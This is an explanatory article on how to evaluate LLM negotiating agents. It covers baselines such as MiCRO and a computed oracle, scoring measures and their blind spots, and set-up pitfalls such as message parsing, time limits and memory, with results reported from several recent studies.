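The guarantees also depend on the opponent. De Jonge calls a player consistent if it doesn't go back on its own choices. His example of an inconsistent player is a seller who asks for $100, is offered $75, and then lowers the price to $50. Against a consistent opponent, MiCRO never gets a deal below its balance value. De Jonge later proved, in 2024, that under conditions that ANAC's scenarios typically meet, a consistent player facing MiCRO can do no better than using MiCRO itself. An LLM that lost track of an earlier offer would be inconsistent, so the proof wouldn't apply to it.

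### More parties and fewer rounds

With three parties, it isn't clear whose offers MiCRO should count. The 2025 version uses the opponent that has proposed the fewest different deals. If it used the one that had proposed the most, two MiCRO players would keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third party conceded nothing. The new version also counts accepting an offer as a concession, because otherwise the talks could get stuck with one party accepting an old offer, another refusing it, and nobody proposing anything new.

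In ten scenarios from 2015, this version of MiCRO averaged 0.814, against 0.805 for the 2018 winner, 0.796 for PonPoko, the 2017 winner, and 0.758 for the 2015 winner. The gap between the top two may be due to chance. There were two equilibria, one where all three parties use MiCRO and get 0.84 each, and one where all three use PonPoko and get 0.75 each. When one of the other two parties used PonPoko and the other used MiCRO, MiCRO was the worst of the four choices for the third party. MiCRO is a strong baseline here too, but its score depends heavily on which strategies the other parties use.

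The small number of rounds is a bigger obstacle for anyone testing LLMs. MiCRO moves at most one place down its list per turn, so in ten turns it gets no further than its tenth-best deal. That is enough to cover all nine lathe deals, but less than 2% of the 720 deals in Abdelnabi and colleagues' game. In a negotiation over a price in whole euros, a MiCRO buyer who started at €800 would be at €809 by its tenth offer. With so few rounds, MiCRO would in practice be a Hardliner, and beating it would show little about an LLM's negotiating ability.

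An evaluator could get around this by giving MiCRO a shorter list, say ten prices spread evenly over the range. That changes the scenario's balance, so the evaluator would have to check the balance again. For a short negotiation over a single price, the timetable players are easier to defend as baselines. De Jonge intended MiCRO as a yardstick for other strategies, not for practical use or for negotiating with people.

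### Simple rules against thirteen LLMs

TERMS-Bench, the price-haggling test by Zhang and colleagues, has both simple baselines and a computed one. The computed baseline is possible because the counterpart is a program with known rules. The counterpart has a hidden type, made up of its reservation price, its urgency to make a deal, and its stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. On each turn, it accepts with a probability that rises as the offer improves and the deadline approaches. If it makes a new offer, it moves part of the remaining distance to its reservation price, about 26% for a neutral counterpart of middling urgency, before random noise and any reaction to the agent's last moves. GPT-5.2 then puts the decision into words but cannot change it.

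Each agent played the same 1,800 negotiations of up to ten rounds. With every offer, each simple baseline gives up a fixed 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to its limit. A buyer with a limit of €1,000 who starts at €800 would next offer €860, €902 and €931 under the 30% rule, and €802, €804 and €806 under the 1% rule.

The table shows how some of the players did when a deal was possible. The third column is the average share of the available gain, counting failed talks as zero, and the last column compares each player with the computed optimum.

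| Player | Deals reached | Share of the gain | % of computed optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 67% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 57% |
| 30% rule | 99.9% | 39% | 43% |
| 10% rule | 94.5% | 29% | 33% |
| 1% rule | 92.2% | 27% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 19% | 22% |

All three rules beat GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model that failed to close nearly half of the possible deals. The other 12 LLMs, all recent models in early 2026, beat all three rules. The 30% rule closed as many deals as Doubao and more than Claude, but on worse terms.

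The gap in profit was also large. In a version with business costs, Claude Opus 4.6 made $68,592 over 192 scenarios, while the best fixed rule made $48,776. Claude missed 29% of the available profit, the rule missed 50%, and GPT-4o mini missed 80%. GPT-4o mini walked away from two thirds of the negotiations and lost money on about a third of the deals it made.

These rules are rather weak baselines, though. The 1% rule got only 30% of the gain in the deals it made, compared with 39% for the 30% rule, even though conceding slowly should lead to fewer but better deals. Holding firm is unlikely to explain such poor prices, so the 1% rule probably lost most of the value by accepting the counterpart's offers too easily. A timetable player with a strict acceptance rule might have come closer to the LLMs. The simple rule in the scoreable games did much better against LLMs, so the result can depend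 on which rule the evaluator writes.

### What an oracle is optimal against

Zhang and colleagues call their computed optimum an oracle. They compute it with dynamic programming, which starts at the last turn and works backwards. Suppose the buyer of the lathe is willing to pay up to €1,000 and is negotiating only the price. The dealer's lowest price is either €750 or €900, with equal probability, and the dealer accepts any offer at or above it. The buyer can make two offers.

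If an offer of €750 has failed, the dealer's limit must be €900. The best last offer is then €900, which gains the buyer €100. Starting with €750 therefore gains the buyer €250 half of the time and €100 the other half, or €175 on average. Starting with €900 would gain only €100, so the optimal plan is to offer €750 and, if that fails, €900.

The oracle in TERMS-Bench does the same on a larger scale, with about 300 possible counterpart types, 50 prices and ten rounds. It keeps a probability for each type and updates these probabilities after every move by Bayes' rule. On each turn it compares three options. Accepting gives it the utility of the offer on the table, and leaving gives it 0. Proposing a price *p* is worth, on average over the types,

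*a* × *u*(*p*) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*) × *V*

where *a* is the probability that this type accepts, *u*(*p*) is the agent's gain at that price, *w* is the probability that the counterpart walks away if it doesn't accept, and *V* is the value of carrying on, which the program has already computed for the next turn.

The computed optimum relies on knowing how the counterpart behaves. Suppose the lathe dealer refuses every first offer on principle. The "optimal" buyer would conclude that the limit was €900 and always pay €900, gaining €100. A buyer who offered €750 twice would gain €125 on average. Because an oracle computed for one counterpart can lose to a simple rule against another, a model that reaches 77% of the oracle's result in TERMS-Bench would not necessarily reach 77% of the best possible result against other counterparts. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the oracle as a reference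 point inside the test.

Some LLMs did better than the oracle when given extra information. To find out why the models fell short without it, Zhang and colleagues gave them the correct probabilities for the counterpart's type in one run and the true type in another. For Claude Opus 4.7, the probabilities closed only 1% of the gap to the oracle. Being told the true type improved its result by another 130% of the gap, which put it well above the oracle.

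This can happen for two reasons. First, the LLM in that run had the counterpart's exact reservation price, while the oracle had only probabilities. Second, the oracle is approximate. To keep the computation manageable, it models reservation prices in steps of 50 and urgency in five levels, so its plan can be slightly wrong for a counterpart that falls between the steps. For an agent with the normal information, the oracle is still hard to match, partly because it receives the tone behind the counterpart's messages directly, while an LLM has to infer it from the text.

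The comparison also helps with diagnosis. For GPT-4o mini, 98% of the gap remained even after it knew the true type, so its trouble was using information rather than getting it. All 13 models earned less when the counterpart's tone matched its stance than when its messages were neutral, although a matching tone should have helped them. The loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the available gain, and for four models it could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much. They could isolate the effect of tone because each pair of counterparts they compared used the same pricing rules.

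### An equilibrium as the yardstick

If both sides are LLMs, researchers can't compute a best reply because neither side follows known rules. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses game theory instead. In its 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller agree on an order quantity and a total payment. The seller makes the goods for 30 each and the buyer resells them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, around 80 units, or low, around 40. The quantity determines how much they can earn together, and the payment determines how they split it.

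Their baseline is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's, given its beliefs, and each side updates those beliefs correctly from the offers it sees. Here the equilibrium leads to quick deals, averaging 1.25 rounds. If the buyer opens, the two agree in the first round. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts its proposal, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two.

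In the main experiment, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with copies of itself. They agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit, but took 2.98 rounds on average. The prompts gave each side a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9, which reduced the value of later deals. A deal in the third round kept 81% of its value at 0.9 but only 16% at 0.4. With this discounting, the LLMs achieved 66% of the highest possible profit, compared with 96% for the equilibrium.

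Discounting also changed how the models ranked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max both achieved 98.7% without it. With it, Gemini kept 79% after needing 2.45 rounds, and Qwen kept 51% after needing 3.75. But few firms lose a tenth of a contract's value in the seconds that a round between two LLMs takes, so Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test and report both. When they removed discounting from the prompts, the negotiations got longer, but the models ranked the same on value created.

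The three weakest models, one from each company, accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although their instructions told them to refuse. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. A program that calculates the profit and rejects anything negative would never make this mistake, so it is the first baseline to compare with a weak model, and the comparison doesn't require an equilibrium. Liang and Xu recommend such a check as a safeguard.

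The oracle takes the counterpart as given and measures one agent, but the equilibrium assumes that both sides play it, so evaluators should attribute a shortfall from the equilibrium to the pair. An LLM seller might turn down the offer it should accept in equilibrium, and then even a perfect buyer would need more rounds. To find out how much of the delay the buyer causes, an evaluator would have to run the equilibrium buyer strategy against the same LLM seller.

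## Scoring what the agents achieve

Two LLM agents that reach a deal in every negotiation may be cooperating well or settling each time for much less than they could have had. Some common measures can't distinguish these cases, even in a scenario with only three possible deals.

### Nice or Die

In Nice or Die, from ANAC's 2011 final, two agents choose among three deals, which give them utilities of (0.16, 1), (0.3, 0.3) and (1, 0.16). If they fail to agree, both get 0. Agents that always take the equal deal get 0.3 each, while agents that alternate between the two unequal deals average (0.16 + 1) / 2 = 0.58 each, nearly twice as much. In the table, *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the two agents' utilities.

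| Measure | Formula | Always the equal deal | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | deals ÷ negotiations | 100% | 100% |
| Own utility | average of *U*₁ | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Joint utility | average of *U*₁ + *U*₂ | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| Distance to the efficient deals | average distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient deal | 0 | 0 |
| Fairness gap, deal by deal | average difference between *U*₁ and *U*₂ | 0 | 0.84 |
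| Fairness gap, long run | difference between the agents' average utilities | 0 | 0 |

Both pairs have the same agreement rate and the same distance to the efficient deals. The distance is the same because all three deals are Pareto-efficient, as leaving the equal deal always lowers one agent's utility by 0.14. Own utility and joint utility are higher for the pair that takes turns. The fairness gap is smaller for the other pair, but only if the evaluator calculates it deal by deal.

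Taking turns works only if the agents meet again and remember what happened. ANAC's agents couldn't take turns in 2011, because the organisers started a new copy of each agent for every negotiation. Yet Baarslag and colleagues report that HardHeaded averaged 0.571 in this scenario, almost what turn-taking would give. It could have got a utility of 1 in about half of its negotiations and 0.16 in the rest, or 1 in 57% of them and no deal in the others. Its opponents would have averaged 0.59 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, so an agent's own utility is weak evidence of how it treats the other side.

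### What each measure misses

The **agreement rate** is close to its maximum for many LLMs. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), LLMs playing customers and suppliers agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations. However, 15.1% of those contracts were not good for both sides, and the models often passed over a better proposal than the one they finally accepted. A high agreement rate is a bad sign when no deal can suit both parties.

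**Own utility** is hard to compare across scenarios. In the 2011 Company Acquisition scenario, every possible deal gives both sides at least 0.5, so an average of 0.75 is unremarkable. In Energy, the same average would have beaten every finalist, since none averaged more than 0.682.

**Share of surplus** corrects for this when the parties are bargaining over a price. If the buyer will pay at most *b*, the seller will accept no less than *s*, and they agree on a price *p*, then

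buyer's share = (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*)

and the seller gets the rest. If the lathe buyer would pay up to €1,000 and the dealer would accept €750, a price of €900 gives the buyer 40% and the dealer 60%. Because the shares always add up to 100%, they don't show how much value the agents created. A share of 40% also counts the same whether the parties are dividing €250 or €5.

Liang and Xu measured both how much value the models created and how they divided it. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. But the strongest model from each company achieved between 98% and 100% of the highest possible joint profit, so these three models would look almost the same if judged by joint profit alone.

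**Joint utility** has the opposite weakness, since it ignores who gets what. It also assumes that 0.1 of utility is worth as much to one party as to the other. When price is the only issue, the joint gain is the same at every price between the two parties' limits, so the measure shows only whether they made a deal.

**Distance to the efficient deals** shows how much value the parties wasted. For a deal with utilities *U*₁ and *U*₂, it is the smallest value of

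√((*U*₁ − *E*₁)² + (*U*₂ − *E*₂)²)

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the utilities of a Pareto-efficient deal. The middle deal for the lathe, €900 in two weeks, is 0.22 away from €1,000 in one week. But a deal that gives the dealer everything is itself efficient, so its distance is 0.

**Distance to the Nash solution** uses the same formula with the Nash solution as the only target. This penalises lopsided deals, but it can rank deals differently from the product of gains, which the Nash solution maximises. The Nash solution for the lathe is €1,000 in one week. The middle deal is 0.22 away from it and €900 in one week is 0.40 away, so the middle deal scores better. Yet €900 in one week is efficient, and its product of gains is twice as large (0.06 against 0.03). An evaluator who wants to apply Nash's criterion should therefore compare the products directly.

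Another difficulty is that the ranking of deals can depend on whether lotteries are allowed, as they are in Nash's theory. In Nice or Die, the two unequal deals tie for the Nash solution if lotteries are excluded, each with a utility product of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for the equal deal. A coin toss between the unequal deals gives each agent 0.58 on average, which raises the product to 0.34. The equal deal is 0.40 away from that point and each unequal deal is 0.59 away, so the equal deal scores better when distance is measured from the lottery.

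The **fairness gap** is 0 when talks fail and both sides get nothing, so two agents that never agree look perfectly fair. The gap also depends on whether the evaluator compares the parties' utilities or their gains over their reservation values. At €1,000 in one week, the lathe parties' utilities differ by 0.1, but their gains differ by 0.3.

**Deals below the reservation value** are mistakes that an average score can hide. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues count each one as a critical violation. The scoreable games also track what Pollo and colleagues call "wrong deals", proposals worth less to the proposing agent than its minimum, which catches mistakes even when the other side doesn't accept them. Both counts ignore the size of the loss, and an agent that refuses everything can have a perfect record.

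**Time taken** can mean rounds, seconds or the value lost to delay. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the strongest models needed 3.25 rounds on average and achieved 98.9% of the possible joint profit, while the weakest needed 2.75 rounds and achieved 91.0%. Scoring speed alone would have favoured the weakest models. When Liang and Xu discounted later deals, both groups achieved about 65%, so the discount they assumed cancelled out the strongest models' advantage.

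None of these measures covers how the parties feel about the deal, so *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) scored price negotiations on satisfaction as well as utility.

### When failed talks drop out of the average

Suppose two buyers each visit the same ten dealers and can pay up to €1,000 for a lathe. Four dealers will sell for €800, and the other six want at least €920. The first buyer never pays more than €800. The second pays €800 where it can and €920 elsewhere.

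| | Deals | Average price per deal | Average gain per dealer visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| First buyer | 4 | €800 | €80 |
| Second buyer | 10 | €872 | €128 |

The second buyer did at least as well with every dealer, but its average price is worse because the first buyer's average leaves out the six dealers with whom it reached no deal. This selection bias affects any measure that counts only completed deals, including the share of surplus.

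Results for completed deals can differ greatly from results across all attempts. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) compared buyers that chose their own prices with buyers that followed a fixed schedule, raising their offers steadily from 50% to 100% of their budget. DeepSeek-V3.2 paid $176 per completed deal with the schedule and $287 without it. But it closed only 12.2% of its negotiations with the schedule, compared with all of them without it, and its average profit per attempt was $6.30 with the schedule and $14.40 without.

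But closing fewer deals can raise profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed nearly all of its negotiations without the schedule and 67% with it, yet its profit per attempt rose from $6.10 to $40.60 with the schedule. Average price and deal rate would each have been misleading for one of these two models, while profit per attempt works for both.

The remedy is to average over all negotiations and score a failed one at the agent's reservation value, which is zero only if the agent has no alternative. The lathe buyer gets 0.4 by walking away. If the evaluator recorded that as 0, the buyer would score higher by accepting a deal worth 0.3.

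### Why ANAC does not count wins

ANAC has usually ranked agents by their average utility. The 2024 contest did too, according to the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023). Baarslag and colleagues discuss instead counting how many negotiations an agent wins by getting more than its opponent.

Counting wins has some appeal because a few scenarios can decide an average. HardHeaded won the 2011 final even though it had the best score in only three of the eight scenarios, and the runner-up, Gahboninho, had the best score in two. Both gained much of their lead in the two scenarios with strong opposition.

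But counting wins would reward agents for harming their opponents. At €1,000 in one week, the lathe buyer gets 0.6 and the dealer gets 0.7, so the buyer loses. If the buyer walks away, it gets 0.4 and the dealer gets 0.2, so the buyer wins even though both are worse off. Baarslag and colleagues give the example of an agent that delays a deal while the deal loses value for both sides. Researchers have seen such spite in auctions, and ANAC's organisers did not want to encourage it.

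Scoring by average utility doesn't completely remove the temptation to let talks fail, because a contestant still wants to finish above its rivals. The only way to get anything from a Hardliner is to give in, which usually raises the Hardliner's average far more than the contestant's, so the contestant may prefer no deal. The temptation is weaker if the evaluator compares each agent with a baseline instead of ranking the agents against each other.

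### Separating offers from talk

All these measures require knowing what the agents agreed to, which can be unclear when they bargain in free text. If a seller writes that most people pay around €850, that could be an offer or just a remark. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by giving each agent separate tools for making an offer, answering one, sending a message and quitting. Only an accepted offer counts as a deal, so a program can compute the result without interpreting the conversation.

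Liang and Xu instead had GPT-4o mini extract the final terms from the conversation. They checked a sample of 300 negotiations with a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models always agreed on whether there was a deal, and they agreed on the payment in all but one of 276 deals. In the exception, an agent had entered the price per unit instead of the total. The researchers searched all the data and found four such cases, which they corrected. These errors are rare but can be very large. If the agents agreed on 80 units at 45 each, the program would record a payment of 45 instead of 3,600, and a profitable sale would look like a large loss for the seller.

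Separate tools also have a drawback. Bergemann and colleagues' agents can attach a side offer to a price, and their instructions encourage them to discuss bonuses and bundles. The score counts only the price, so a buyer who gets free delivery earns no credit for it.

The researchers measure three things. Individual rationality means never accepting a price beyond one's own limit. Strategic effectiveness is the share of the surplus an agent gets in completed deals. Allocative efficiency is how often the two agents reach a deal when one is possible. Five models from 2025 negotiated over 600 products in every pairing and in both roles, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 200 of the products, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so no deal could suit both.

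The table's last column gives the percentage of these impossible cases in which the model, as seller, sold below its own limit. The other columns cover cases where a good deal was possible.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as buyer | Deals as seller | Sold below limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% | 0.7% |
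| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% | 1.9% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share and also closed the most deals, so it didn't lose deals by bargaining hard. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, then came down quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, yet it got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

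The seller had an advantage because it named the first price. Even when o3 negotiated with itself, the seller took 68% of the surplus. An evaluator who tested one model only as a seller and another only as a buyer would mostly measure the effect of the role.

The violations also depended on the opponent. As a buyer, o3 almost never broke its own limit, but it got sellers to break theirs in 5% of the impossible cases. GPT-4.1, as a seller, broke its limit in 11.5% of its cases against o3. If an evaluator recorded only o3's own violations, o3 would look nearly perfect while its counterparts lost money. A test of cooperation should also count the losses that an agent's opponents accept.

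Bergemann and colleagues then trained smaller models, with results that depend heavily on the measure. They first taught a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate another model's negotiations. As a seller against GPT-4.1, it got 39% of the surplus in completed deals before training and between 51% and 68% after. But its deal rate fell from 97% to 49%. Counting failed negotiations as zero, its overall share of the surplus fell from 38% to at most 33%.

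In a second stage, the researchers trained the models by rewarding good results. The profit part of the reward was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss. After this training, the deal rates recovered and the shares fell back. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, had sold below its limit to GPT-4.1 in 0.5% of the impossible cases before this stage, and did so in 4% afterwards. The researchers blame the reward, which gave the model no reason to prefer walking away to a bad deal. That is plausible but not the whole explanation, since the larger model had the same reward and almost never made this mistake.

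### A score fitted to human choices

Oh and colleagues take a different approach in AgoraBench, a test in which an LLM buyer bargains with an LLM seller in nine kinds of market, including monopolies and sales with payment by instalments. They score the buyer with a formula called MERIT:

MERIT = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × product match

The surplus share is the same as above, with the seller's cost as its limit. The price reduction is how far the buyer lowered the price, as a fraction of the gap between the first asking price and the seller's cost. The product match is the similarity between the descriptions of what the buyer bought and what it wanted. A failed negotiation scores 0.

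To set the weights, the researchers recruited 180 people online, showed each person 20 pairs of negotiations, and asked which negotiation in each pair was better for the buyer. They then fitted the formula to these choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, MERIT scored 0.80 at predicting the choices and profit alone scored 0.68. However, the participants were judging other people's purchases, and the researchers dropped anyone who gave unexpected answers to too many check questions.

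In one of the test's negotiations, a camera costs the seller $400, the seller first asks for $550, and the buyer can pay up to $500. If they agree on $450, the buyer gets half of the surplus and two thirds of the possible price reduction. The camera is the one the buyer wanted, so the product match is 1, and the total MERIT score is 2.20. At $500 the buyer gains nothing, but MERIT is still 1.40. Even a deal at $520, above the buyer's limit, scores more than 1, while walking away scores 0.

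The buyer thus gets 1.10 points just for buying the right camera. This may reflect what people want, since someone who needs a camera is disappointed to go home without one. But it also makes MERIT partly a measure of how often agents reach a deal. When GPT-5.1 chose its own prices, it closed 99.6% of its negotiations and made $22.50 per attempt. With the fixed schedule, it closed only 50.4% but made $25.10 per attempt. Its MERIT score fell from 1.85 to 1.42 even though its profit rose.

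The product match also only roughly measures preferences, because it is based on wording rather than on what the buyer would accept as a substitute. For a buyer who wants a flagship smartphone, a budget phone scores 0.77 and a gaming phone 0.74.

Still, the formula was useful as advice. When Oh and colleagues put it in the prompts and told the buyers to maximise it, profit per attempt rose from $22.50 to $30.70 for GPT-5.1 and from $14.40 to $24.10 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and the buyers lost almost no deals. They reported profit, prices and deal rates alongside MERIT because a single score can hide trade-offs.

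### One number or several

A firm choosing between two agents needs to weigh a better price against a missed deal, and training usually needs a single number. Fixing the formula in advance also stops evaluators from picking whichever measure favours their own agent. Some combined scores are easy to interpret. Bergemann and colleagues multiply the share of surplus by the deal rate, which gives o3 46% as a buyer and 74% as a seller. This is roughly the average share with failed talks counted as zero, so it also addresses the selection bias.

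But very different agents can get the same combined score. One that takes 90% of the surplus in half of its negotiations scores 45%, and so does one that takes 50% in nine out of ten. The first leaves its partners with an average of 5% of the surplus, and the second with 45%. MERIT has the same limitation, since it scores only the buyer.

An average is also a poor way to measure violations, because many small gains can hide one ruinous deal. Bergemann and colleagues formally define the utility of a deal beyond an agent's limit as minus infinity, which no number of good deals could offset. They report the violation rate separately in their results.

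If an agent represents one client, its average utility over all negotiations is a reasonable main score, as long as the evaluator scores failed negotiations at the reservation value and reports violations alongside the average. To judge cooperation, the evaluator also needs at least the other side's average utility.

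## Setting up language models as negotiators

ANAC's ranking of HardHeaded above Gahboninho compares two programs that anyone can run again. An LLM's score is less definite, because the same model can bargain differently with another prompt, another message format or a time limit in seconds instead of turns. Some set-up choices also produce errors that look like bargaining traits. For example, a model will seem stubborn if the software fails to recognise its acceptances.

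### What is being tested

Liang and Xu kept the prompt the same and changed the model. They warn that their results describe how the models behave under that prompt, not the models' built-in leanings. They contrast their design with that of a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues, who kept the model the same and had different people write the prompts. In that study, the results depended substantially on who wrote the prompt.

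A single number in a prompt can strongly affect how a negotiation turns out. The discount factors in Liang and Xu's prompts explained 90% of the variation that their main design produced in how the parties split the profit. The model's capability, the level of demand and who opened explained the rest. When a buyer's true discount factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more as buyers if the prompt gave a lower figure.

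Bergemann and colleagues gave the models they tested tools, including one for looking up past prices. In the prompt, they also advised the models to open aggressively, make smaller concessions over time, and use pressure tactics. o3's very high opening prices as a seller could therefore reflect its own bargaining tendencies or how well it follows advice. Running o3 again without the advice would help to separate the two.

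In some systems, the LLM makes no bargaining decisions. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent in which a fixed set of rules computes every price and the LLM only writes the messages. If that agent gets good prices, it is mostly because of the rules.

NegotiateBench, a public leaderboard, has LLMs write programs that negotiate how to divide objects such as books, hats and balls. After each session, every LLM gets its old code, the leaderboard and some sample negotiations against the top program, then revises its code. This tests whether a model can program a strategy and improve it from results. A program can check every offer against its own values without arithmetic errors, and opponents can't talk it into a bad deal. The LLM that wrote it might still sell below its own limit in a conversation, so a high place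 on this leaderboard is weak evidence of how well the model would bargain directly.

### Recognising a deal

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced LAMEN, a test platform with an early way of separating offers from talk. Two agents settle matters such as the rent for a flat. On each turn, an agent writes a private note listing the terms it would accept, and then a public message. The agents reach a "soft" agreement if their notes match. A "hard" agreement also requires both to write "We agree on all issues."

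The choice between these definitions changes the ranking. When models negotiated with their own copies, Anthropic's Claude 2 had the highest rate of soft agreements, at 61%, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of hard agreements, at 40%, compared with 26% for Claude 2. In about a third of Claude 2's games, the notes matched but at least one model failed to write the required sentence, so an evaluator who counted only hard agreements might mistake Claude 2 for a tough bargainer.

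*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) presents NegotiationArena, a platform where agents put their offers, messages and reasoning between separate tags. An agent accepts by writing the word ACCEPT in the right place. These tags make offers easy to extract, but only if the agents follow the format.

A more recent paper, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), directly compares free text with a fixed message format. Two of Meta's Llama models negotiated how to divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. In one version the agents wrote freely. In another they had to use the fixed format, and in a third a program also checked each message and returned invalid ones to the sender.

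In an early run with free text, the smaller Llama reached agreement in 70% of sessions, compared with 93% for the larger one. The researchers then found faults in the program that detected acceptances. In a new run with a corrected program, the smaller model made 27 deals in 30 sessions, or 90%. The researchers read the three failures and found that two were real agreements. In one, an agent had called a split "the agreed-upon allocation" but never written ACCEPT. In the other, an agent had written ACCEPT, but not on its own line. The true rate was therefore about 97%, and the large apparent difference between the models had almost disappeared.

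A similar fault nearly produced a false finding about honesty. In an auction where bidders do best to bid exactly what the item is worth to them, the software took the first number in a response as the bid. When the larger Llama numbered the steps of its reasoning, the software recorded a step number. After fixing this, Albayaydh and Zhao found that the model had bid exactly what the item was worth to it in all 30 trials.

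The fixed format produced agreement in every session for both models, but removing talk altogether can change the bargaining. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%. The buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% when GPT-5-mini negotiated with itself, while two Gemini models shifted in favour of the seller and five models showed no detectable change. If agents will bargain in text in actual use, it is better to keep the messages and separate the binding offers from them, as Bergemann and colleagues did.

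### Invalid moves and misread goals

Evaluators also have to decide what happens when an agent makes an impossible offer or the software can't read its answer. NegotiateBench treats an error, an invalid offer or a delay of more than five seconds as walking away, which leaves both sides with nothing. NegotiationArena interrupts the game, while Albayaydh and Zhao's checking program sends the message back with an explanation. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* gave its language models 90 seconds per call and two retries.

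The strict rules make sense for an agent that will run unattended, since its user loses the deal whether it refuses or crashes. But an evaluator who records both as "no deal" can't tell a firm negotiator from a broken one. Suppose a lathe buyer receives ten good offers, accepts eight, refuses one and sends an unreadable answer to the other. Its agreement rate of 80% would look like toughness, although one of the two failures was a formatting error. More forgiving rules also have a drawback, because the result then describes the model together with its checker and may not hold without it.

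An agent can also follow the format and pursue the wrong goal. In NegotiationArena's price negotiations, sellers had production costs of 40 and were supposed to get as much as they could. GPT-3.5 wrote in 20% of its games that its goal was to sell for exactly 40. It had misread its instructions, but judged on price alone, it would look like a generous or weak seller. Bianchi and colleagues noticed the error because their format required agents to restate their goals.

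These mistakes can also affect the other agent. In one game, GPT-4 had $100 to divide and offered GPT-3.5 half. GPT-3.5 replied that each should give the other $50, although it had no money. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake but raised its offer to $60, and after another confused reply to $70, which GPT-3.5 eventually accepted. Judged only by the money each agent received, GPT-3.5 negotiated better, despite its confusion.

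Before a session, an easy precaution is to ask each agent to state its goal, its limit and its utility from a few sample deals. A program can check the answers, and the evaluator can then report misunderstandings separately from bargaining results.

### Seconds and turns

Time limits can make a competent agent look unwilling to make a deal. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1 negotiated a job contract with limits of four to six minutes. The simulation timed each message as if it were spoken at 150 words per minute. An average message of 93 words therefore took 37 seconds, and a four-minute limit allowed about six messages.

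The agents knew the total time but had no clock, and only 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) ended in a deal. When the researchers added the remaining time to each message, the deal rate rose to 32%. With a limit of five messages in total and no clock, it was 99%. Offers were worth almost the same with and without the time updates, but agents accepted them far more often with the updates. The 4% rate therefore mostly reflects how poorly the agents kept time, and is weak evidence of the model's ability to find a deal.

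In follow-up tests, reminding models of the total time did not consistently help, and telling them to keep track of time helped some models and hurt others. A turn limit avoids the problem when speed isn't part of what is being studied.

Researchers who limit the number of turns must also decide whether to tell agents how many are left. Davidson and colleagues worried that a visible last round would give the final proposer too much power, since the other side must then take the offer or get nothing. But without round numbers, GPT-4 often kept edging towards the middle, for example offering a rent of $925 and later $942, until the game ended without a deal. Showing the numbers raised GPT-4's agreement rate by almost 50% and made little difference to GPT-3.5's. Davidson and colleagues decided to show them.

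### Memory and private notes

An agent needs to remember the current negotiation. When Davidson and colleagues cut old messages from the record, the talks quickly broke down. An evaluator who didn't know about the cut might have blamed the agents for going back on their word. But agents reached more agreements when they could see only their latest private note than when they could see all their notes.

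When agents remember earlier negotiations, their sessions are no longer independent tests. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) studies this deliberately. It prompts agents to list five strategies on every turn and choose the one likely to earn most, given their past interactions with the opponent. Such an agent may take a hard line in its tenth negotiation because it has learned that this opponent gives in. NegotiateBench bars its programs from keeping any data between negotiations. Evaluators who want independent sessions should likewise start each one with an empty record.

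Private notes let evaluators look for mistakes they couldn't see from the offers alone. In LAMEN, an agent sometimes proposed terms worse for itself than those it had just called acceptable in its notes. The offer would look generous on its own, but the note suggests it was a mistake. GPT-4's offers were consistent with its notes 91% of the time, and those of Google's chat-bison 79%. The notes must stay private, or the other side can read the agent's limit.

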